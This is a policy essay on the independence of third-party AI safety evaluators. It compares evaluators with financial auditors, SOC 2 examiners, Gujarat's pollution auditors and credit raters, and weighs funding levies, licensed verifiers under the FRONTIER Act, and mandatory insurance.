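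Safeguards can also make a good warning look bad. Suppose an evaluator forecasts a 40% chance of a serious incident, and the developer responds by adding a safeguard that prevents it. Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, that evaluator scores 0.16, while a complacent one who said 5% scores 0.0025. Evaluators who expected this would warn less, which some clients would welcome. One solution is to register two forecasts, such as 40% without the safeguard and 5% with it, and score only the one whose condition comes true. The other usually can't be tested unless someone can safely run an unprotected copy of the model in isolation. Forecasts of what a model can do without its safeguards largely avoid this problem.

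Exposing an evaluator who consistently favours clients would also take many forecasts. Suppose the true chance is always 40%, but the evaluator always says 5%. After about 30 independent forecasts, the evaluator's average score would typically be worse than an honest evaluator's by twice the margin that luck usually produces. If the true chance is 15% and the evaluator says 5%, reaching that margin would take about 200 forecasts. Because there are so few frontier models to judge, evaluators would need to register many small forecasts about each one. Forecasts about the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so even more would be needed.

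## Independence rules and inspection: the record of financial auditing

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The company pays them and shows them records that investors never see. Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of an audit, because most accounts are sound and a careless audit may never be discovered. American inspectors instead review the files of finished audits to check whether the auditor collected enough evidence, regardless of what happened to the company later.

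### Why lenders and investors trust the result

Private companies in the United States can usually choose whether to have an audit. In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (2011), Michael Minnis found that those with audited accounts paid lower interest and that lenders relied more on their figures. Better-run companies may be more likely to buy an audit, which could explain some of the difference in interest. But lenders would be unlikely to rely more on audited figures if they thought auditors approved whatever the client wrote.

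Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis looked for favouritism more directly in *Does Size Matter?* (2000). They asked whether local offices of the largest American audit firms were more lenient with the clients that paid them the most, and found that the offices were, if anything, stricter with them. The likely reason is that the risk of larger lawsuits and worse publicity if a large client collapses outweighs the incentive to be lenient for the sake of its fees.

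Much of the risk an auditor takes in approving false accounts is legal. Investors can sue, and in 1999 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $335 million to shareholders of one client, Cendant. Such cases are possible because accounting rules define a correct figure and auditing standards set out the evidence an auditor needs, so a court can judge whether the auditor did the job. These shared standards also leave a company less to gain from shopping for a lenient auditor, because competent auditors should largely agree.

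American public companies have had to file audited accounts since the 1930s. A company can dismiss an auditor it finds difficult, but it has to hire another, announce the change within four business days and report any recent disagreements. The dismissed auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with what the company reported. An AI company that stops inviting an evaluator has no comparable duty.

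One drawback of mandatory audits is that they hide which companies would have chosen to be audited. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (2011), studied British private companies after a 2004 reform freed many of them from compulsory audits. Companies that kept their audits got better credit ratings, and those that dropped them got worse ones, because lenders could now learn something from the choice. AI developers that invite evaluators also get some recognition for doing so voluntarily. But a lender can refuse to lend to an unaudited company, while people harmed by an unexamined AI model may never have dealt with its developer.

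### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Compulsory audits, common standards and lawsuits all existed before the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. A month before the bankruptcy, it admitted to overstating profits by nearly $600 million over about four years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to keep it. One of them noted in an email that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

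Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had already collapsed.

Andersen had a famous name to protect, but the partners who handled Enron had far more at stake in keeping the client than the firm as a whole did. Enron was the Houston office's largest client, yet its $52 million in fees made up only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9.3 billion. The profession's system of peer review, in which the large firms reviewed one another's work, did not help either. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review at about the time Enron collapsed.

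### The reforms of 2002

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which deals with several kinds of dependence separately.

**Limits on consulting.** Auditors may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial systems or several other services. They can still sell tax advice if a committee of the client's board approves. The ban reduces the income an auditor could lose by displeasing a client, and keeps auditors from auditing their own work. Evidence that consulting fees had corrupted audits was mixed. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. But Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson published a study the same year that linked such fees to signs that clients were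 manipulating their profits. It is therefore clearer that the ban makes auditors look more independent than that it changes how independent they are.

Under partner rotation, the partner who leads a client's audit and the one who reviews it must leave after five years and stay away for another five. This limits the influence of friendship and habit, and gives a new partner the chance to question old decisions. But the new partner has the same financial reason to please the client, because the firm keeps the account.

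A board committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. Before, this was often done by finance executives, whose own figures the auditor was checking. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors thought committees had become much more active, but said management still had a lot of influence over who got the job. Under the White House accord, a board committee receives the AI auditor's reports, but none of the accord's four layers gives the committee the power to choose the auditor.

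Under the cooling-off rule, a firm can't audit a company if the chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that company's audit within the previous year. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen, its auditor. The rule makes a quick move to the client less attractive, but it covers only a few senior jobs. The American accountants' code of ethics goes further and requires anyone discussing a job with an audit client to report it and leave the audit until the talks end. Under that rule, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to leave the assessment.

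The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the SEC. It registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. Public companies and brokers fund most of its work through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm that dislikes a finding can't retaliate by withdrawing funding.

Inspection mainly raises the chance that someone will discover a bad audit. Under the honesty condition, an auditor facing a 2% chance of exposure can't safely get more than 4% of its income from a client who is 50% likely to leave after an unfavourable report. If inspectors review one audit in 20 and recognise bad work 80% of the time, the chance of exposure rises to about 5.9% and the safe share of income to nearly 12%. The real effect is smaller because one bad inspection seldom destroys a firm. But inspectors mostly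 choose risky audits, which makes them more likely to review a bad one.

### Fee limits in a market with six clients

Codes of ethics also limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client. Under the international code, if a listed company or similar client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, an accountant from outside the firm has to review the audit. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to resign. British rules are stricter. A firm can't audit a listed company if it expects that company's fees to regularly exceed 10% of its income, and the limit for most other companies is 15%.

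An evaluator that worked for all six AI companies in the December agreement, for equal fees and with no other income, would get 16.7% of its income from each. The British rule for listed companies would require it to turn down all six, and the international code would require it to resign from all six after five years. Six clients is an optimistic assumption, and an evaluator with only two would get half of its income from each.

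An evaluator could meet a limit on income from any one client by earning more from other sources. If the six companies each paid $2 million a year, it would need $1.3 million a year from elsewhere to meet a 15% limit, or $8 million to meet a 10% limit. Large consulting companies could do this easily. If the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in its arrangement with Accenture all went to Accenture as fees over five years, it would supply only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue.

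But Andersen would have comfortably passed both tests with Enron as a client, so a limit for AI evaluators should also apply to the unit that does the work, such as Faculty at Accenture. Few units would meet a 10% limit now, so regulators could start with a looser one and tighten it as the market grows. They could also require an outside review of any report on a client above the limit.

### What rotation and inspection achieved

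Rotating audit partners seems to help a little. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied the corrections that Chinese auditors required before companies published their accounts. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), they found more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. Partners evidently work more carefully when a successor is about to see the files. In the United States, Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans found in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017) that companies discovered more past errors after a new partner arrived, but made new errors about as often as before.

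Replacing the whole audit firm has greater drawbacks than replacing only the lead auditor. Italy has long required companies to change firms. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), by Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues, found that new firms there spent more hours on the audit, yet the quality of reported earnings was lower in their first three years than later. New auditors need time to learn a client's business, and an AI evaluator would have even more to learn about a developer's internal systems. An AI company could change the lead evaluator regularly while keeping the same evaluation organisation.

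The evidence for inspection is stronger. For years, some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, including those whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups of auditors had not differed in this way before inspections began, so national differences alone are an unlikely explanation.

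Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied American audit firms in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). Auditors of public companies often also have to judge the controls meant to prevent errors in the accounts. After inspectors criticised a firm's work on controls more heavily, the firm judged more clients' controls inadequate. The increase came among clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong, which suggests the firm was finding real problems and not just protecting itself. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for at least some of the extra care.

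Inspectors needed legal power to do their work. The PCAOB could not properly inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong until 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove the auditors' clients from American stock exchanges. Its first inspections there covered eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven. It has since punished many foreign auditors. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 66 completed cases against foreign firms from 2022 to 2025, nearly half of the total.

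Stricter oversight also drives some auditors away. In an earlier study, DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that they had been worse on average than those that stayed. Clients could find better auditors because thousands remained. So few organisations evaluate AI that losing a handful could leave some developers without a qualified evaluator.

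### The latest inspections

A Part I.A deficiency, the PCAOB's most serious finding about an individual audit, means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) only one restatement among 312 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025. Inspectors mostly choose audits by risk, so the rates below, from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026), probably overstate how common poor work is across all audits.

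| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the networks, with 100 or fewer public clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

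Inspections have not produced steady progress. The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023 before it fell again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Small differences between firms also mean little. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports rates of 5% for Deloitte and 13% for KPMG, but with 64 audits inspected at each firm, that is about three deficient audits at Deloitte and eight at KPMG.

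CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of the fall from 20% to 8% happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000, and asks whether the auditors improved or the inspector became more lenient. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The post also notes that the PCAOB dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, after giving all four the same date the year before. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, so the board may have removed some of them.

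The post admits that this is speculation, and there is evidence against it. The improvement already showed in preliminary results in 2025, before the present chair took over. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* also notes that the new board was not in place during the 2025 inspections. Small American firms, which have much less political influence than the Big Four, improved too. Still, in October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said the organisation was only now working out what had caused the improvement. The law keeps most of the inspection process confidential, so outsiders can't settle the question.

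### An inspector that depends on politicians

The compulsory levy protects the PCAOB from auditors, but not from the government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The PCAOB's 2027 budget is $350 million, down from about $400 million in 2025, and still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

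PCAOB enforcement fell sharply when its previous chair left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the chair left and five afterward. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties came before the departure. In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would require the largest firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

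Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments to decide which clients and subjects to examine. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that this could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. Relying heavily on those assessments would carry the same risk as letting OpenAI decide what its assessors examine.

This doesn't contradict the earlier research on inspections, which covered a PCAOB with more resources and political support. But it means an inspector can become weaker while keeping its name and legal powers. Inspectors of AI evaluators would also need secure funding and fixed terms of office.

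### BF Borgers and the demand for a signature

BF Borgers, a small audit firm in Colorado, had about 350 clients, including Donald Trump's social media company, Trump Media, when the SEC stopped it from auditing public companies in May 2024. The SEC found that the firm had deliberately ignored auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and presented them as new, including records of planning meetings that never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from auditing public companies.

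BF Borgers had so many clients that it didn't depend heavily on any one of them, and fee limits would not have caught it. It sold an auditor's signature, which the law required its clients to have. Some clients may not have known how little work the firm did, but a company that wants only the signature has little reason to ask. PCAOB inspectors had reported serious deficiencies at the firm, but it kept signing audits until the SEC acted. When clients want just a signature, inspection works only if someone quickly stops bad auditors from signing.

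KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and reworked some of the files. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case. *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*, an article from a law firm that represents investors, cites this cheating as one reason for falling confidence in audits. An AI evaluator that knew which of its assessments an inspector would check could do the same, so inspectors should keep their selection secret until the evaluator has finished its files.

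### SOC 2 reports and the accusations against Delve

Software buyers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's examination of the controls that protect customers' data. The supplier pays for the report, decides which systems it covers and describes its own controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. The PCAOB doesn't inspect this work. Oversight comes mainly from reviews by other accounting firms, much as it did for public-company audits before 2002.

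The buyer should want a strict examination, but the employee who asks for the report may only need a document for the file. Chio, who runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers, observes that buyers often relax once they have the report. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, calls the result a "checkbox exercise". If neither side reads the report closely, the cheapest and fastest accountant has an advantage.

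In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a company that automates this work, had invented evidence, written auditors' conclusions for them and sent customers to firms that approved reports without real checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve was a prominent start-up valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

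Delve denied the accusations. In a timeline that Infinity Compliance reposted, Delve's co-founder Karun Kaushik called them "falsified" and "AI-generated". He said that Delve was a software platform that connected customers with independent auditors and had never signed an audit report. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates, and several customers announced they were moving to competitors. Delve later said that someone posing as a customer had breached its systems. In April it parted ways with its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator.

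The departures show that people had lost confidence in Delve, but they don't prove the accusations. Oliver found the accusations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. Even so, Delve's own description shows a conflict of interest that independence rules can miss. An auditor who gets customers through a platform has a reason to please the platform's operator, even if no single customer matters much to the auditor. An evaluator could depend in the same way on a safety consultant who recommends it to AI companies.

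IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that customers could also face legal liability if they relied on flawed certificates.

Frontier AI companies already publish SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, accept that these support specific technical claims, but find little evidence that outside assurance covers how the companies govern themselves or follow their safety frameworks. A customer can learn from a SOC 2 report that a developer restricts access to its servers, but not whether the developer would delay releasing a dangerous model.

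### What AI evaluation still lacks

An auditor can check accounts against accounting rules, but an AI evaluator has no comparable rules for judging whether a model is safe. Two evaluators may therefore reach different verdicts because they asked different questions. Readers may also assume that an evaluator checked more than it did. The SEC warned about this problem in *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work* after crypto companies promoted accountants' limited checks as if they were audits.

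AI evaluators also have no agreed threshold for materiality. In accounting, an error is material if it would probably affect a reasonable investor's judgement, and auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. If a company's pre-tax profit is $200 million, an auditor would normally require a $30 million error to be corrected before approving the accounts, but could usually let a $1 million error stand unless it hid something like a bribe. If an AI model completes two of 100 dangerous requests, one evaluator could call this a minor weakness and another a reason to stop the release, and both could defend their view. Experiments on auditors suggest that people tend to settle such doubts in the client's favour without noticing.

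Setting a threshold before testing would leave less room for this. The threshold could depend on the harm involved, for example allowing a few failures on requests for stolen software but none on requests for help with a biological weapon. The evaluator would still need to use judgement when results are unexpected, as auditors do with small errors that hide bribes.

Laws like Illinois's SB 315 are only beginning to require third-party evaluation. A developer that ends a voluntary evaluation doesn't have to hire a replacement or explain any disagreement. Requiring both would be simpler than agreeing on a full set of safety criteria, and would make it harder for developers to drop an evaluator quietly.

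Nobody inspects AI evaluators' work either, although Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to do so. Auditors of American public companies have to keep their working papers for seven years and show them to inspectors on request. An inspector with the same power over AI evaluators could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment and told the public whether it supported METR's conclusions, without revealing it. Contracts between developers and evaluators would have to allow such inspections from the start, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement would prevent an evaluator from showing its files to anyone else.

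## Changing who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

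### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that changed this system. They worked with the regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The control group kept hiring its own auditors. For the other group, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
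2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

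The researchers also repeated some readings in the control group, which still used the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

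The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. It did so even when the same audit firm worked in both groups, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest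 penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so more honest reporting changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear punishment.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test each separately. There is some evidence that the bonus mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped just as it began, but something else could have changed at the same time. The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and invent the readings, and one who is checked but still needs clients can profit from a reputation for leniency.

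Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither the auditor nor the regulator chooses who audits whom, and the plants pay a fixed price. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment the general method nationally and barred auditors from checking their own earlier work, but another clause still mentions audits that the company itself assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps over authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

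AI evaluators could copy the repeat readings fairly easily for some of their work. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model and compare the results. A judgement that a company's overall risk is low would be much harder to check this way, because two careful teams could disagree without either being dishonest. A bonus for agreement could then lead evaluators to guess what the second team would conclude.

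### Seven possible arrangements

The people who want to change how AI evaluation is funded disagree about who should replace the developer as the one who pays or chooses:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Public assignment board | The developer, at a set price | The board |
| Payment by users | Customers and others who rely on the report | The users |
| Industry levy | All developers, through a shared fund | The fund |
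| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums | The insurer |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a list of licence holders |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors decide whom to fund, and the developer decides whom to admit |

### Why America never created a board to assign raters

A public board could stop evaluator shopping because the developer would no longer choose the evaluator. The United States came close to creating one for credit ratings. In 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken, HousingWire reported. The amendment called for a board to choose which agency gave each new structured product, such as a mortgage security, its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the idea first. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's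 *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012), the SEC then had to set up the system unless it found a better alternative.

The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 but didn't choose among the three options they had considered, which the law firm Orrick lists: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule that helps agencies rate products without being hired, and other ways of paying agencies. The staff instead recommended a round-table discussion, which the SEC held in 2013. That July, a speech in the Congressional Record (2013) criticized the SEC for still not proposing meaningful reforms. In 2021 the House Financial Services Committee (2021) was again asking whether the industry needed more reform, and the board still doesn't exist.

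Part of the reason is that assignment raised unsettled questions, including who would set the fees. Congress also asked the SEC to consider moral hazard, in this case the risk that investors might take less care if they thought the government stood behind the ratings. Critics added that a rating agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve.

Delay was also politically easier, because the law let the SEC keep looking for alternatives and few powerful groups wanted the change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, identified seven other ways to pay rating agencies, none of which was in use (GAO 2012). Some of the people who had devised them saw little point in developing them further because regulators and legislators seemed unlikely to adopt them.

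An AI board would have fewer evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, some with ties to one another or to developers. Few of them could assess both biological risks and a model's attempts to deceive its developer, so the board would have to match evaluators to subjects and might have only one or two candidates for some. It should also assign evaluators for several years at a time, because a new one needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors.

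As a smaller step, a developer could nominate three qualified evaluators and the board could draw one at random. A developer that knew which of the three was most lenient would then have a one-in-three chance of getting it, instead of being able to choose it. The developer could still nominate three lenient evaluators, so the board would need the power to reject a list.

### Payment by users

Users lose money if a model fails them, so they have a better reason than its developer to want an accurate report. But credit ratings paid for by investors have not been consistently more accurate than those paid for by issuers. AI users would also have trouble sharing the cost of a report. Suppose a report costs $1 million and would be worth $300,000 to each of ten companies. It would be worth $3 million to them in total, but none would buy it alone, and each would prefer that the others paid.

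Users also have little reason to pay for tests of dangers to other people. A bank that uses a chatbot wants to know whether it gives customers wrong answers, but may not care much whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. Large buyers, especially governments, could overcome some of these problems by refusing to buy a model without an independent evaluation. They would still learn little about models that a developer uses only internally, because those aren't for sale.

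### A levy on AI companies

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a shared fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. It suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. The paper estimates that the largest companies would each pay between $10 million and $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would have to stop working with a company after a set period.

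A levy could also depend on revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, so a 0.1% levy would raise $17 million a quarter, or $68 million a year at that rate. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government evaluators, has put its funding at £66 million a year (somewhat less than $90 million). The levy on Anthropic could therefore pay for about three-quarters of such an institute.

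The amount would be unpredictable, though. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so the levy would have raised only $1.4 million. An evaluator whose funding grows twelvefold can't hire and train people twelve times as fast. The fund would need to save money in good years, partly so that evaluators could keep their staff if the industry shrank.

It would also have to decide which revenue to count. Google's parent company took in about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. A 0.1% levy on all of it would raise about $400 million, but a levy on AI revenue alone would lead to arguments over how much search advertising revenue to count as AI revenue. A levy on AI investment would raise similar questions about data centres that are also used for other computing.

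Who controls the fund matters more than the rate. Under the honesty condition, the chance of exposure must be at least q (the chance of losing the client) times f (the client's share of the evaluator's income). For an evaluator paid entirely by a shared fund, f is 100%. If the fund is well run and would drop the evaluator over an unwelcome report only 5% of the time, a 5% chance of exposure is enough. But if developers dominate the fund's board and q is 50%, the chance of exposure must be at least 50%. An evaluator with six equal clients, each 50% likely to leave, would need only about 8%. A fund controlled by developers could therefore be worse than ordinary fees, because the evaluator would have no other income.

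Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, to bring together the fund's first members and provide its first money. This is practical because the forum already has a safety fund to build on. But a company that disliked a report could threaten to leave a voluntary scheme. A legal duty to pay, like the levy that funds inspections of American auditors, would remove that threat.

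### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would let developers keep choosing and paying their evaluators but require them to choose ones licensed by the government. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, supports a version called private governance and compares it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's idea into model legislation. According to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), supporters argue that legislators and agencies know less about AI than the companies do and can't keep rules up to date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology and that competition would push them to improve their methods.

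The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply its toughest rules to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks, including those from models used only internally.

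Some of the bill's terms are much better than those evaluators work under now. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft first. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and explain the redactions. Federal officials could read the full version and challenge redactions that went too far. The government could also order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, somewhat like the repeat readings in Gujarat.

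The bill has neither of Gujarat's other main changes, random assignment and payment from a central fund. It would also leave verifiers a lot of room for judgement, because it defines an acceptable level of risk control as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could weigh these very differently, and a developer could choose the one whose conclusion it preferred.

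The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. The only exception would be for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small evaluators would accept the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the threat of being sued is one of the main reasons financial auditors take care, and under this bill the main risk to a verifier would be losing its licence.

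Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, the lead sponsors, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Fathom (2026) called it "the most complete federal framework yet" for independent verification. Some in the industry had objected to the audits in an earlier version as too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

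By Weil's account in July, Connecticut had gone further than any other state, with a pilot scheme that lets it approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia had asked a state commission to study the idea. SB 813, a California bill that Fathom supported, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.

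### The case for insurers

Weil is a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, which republished the essay. Weil thinks licensed verifiers would repeat the history of the credit-rating agencies. Developers would look for the most lenient verifier, so verifiers would compete by being lenient. A certificate that also protected developers from lawsuits would make this worse, because developers would then do only what they needed to get the certificate.

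Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer could hire the same specialists as a verifier, but it would pay if those specialists underestimated the risk. It could also demand repairs as a condition of cover and keep checking throughout the policy. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, without having to judge which models were safe.

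Supporters of licensing answer that the government can take away a lenient verifier's licence. Weil replies that the government would need real expertise to recognise leniency and, with that expertise, would have much less need for private verifiers. The results from Gujarat weaken this reply somewhat, but only for tests that someone can repeat. The regulator there didn't need to know more than the auditors, because outside engineers could repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements.

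Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and other products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet people trust its mark. Weil notes that UL began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. On this account, UL still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought anything from the developer.

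One weakness of the insurance plan is that the developer would still choose the insurer. An insurer competing for a large client may persuade itself that the risk is small, especially if the people who sell the policy will have moved on before a claim arrives. Some insurers may not want the business at all. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary company policies. Weil points out that insurers have covered new risks, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors, without a long record of losses, by charging more when they were unsure. This is convincing for harms that happen fairly often and that an insurer can afford.

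The plan does much less about rare disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it can pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that large, and its insurer could pay at most $10 billion, the expected cost would be $16 billion a year to society but only $10 million to the insurer.

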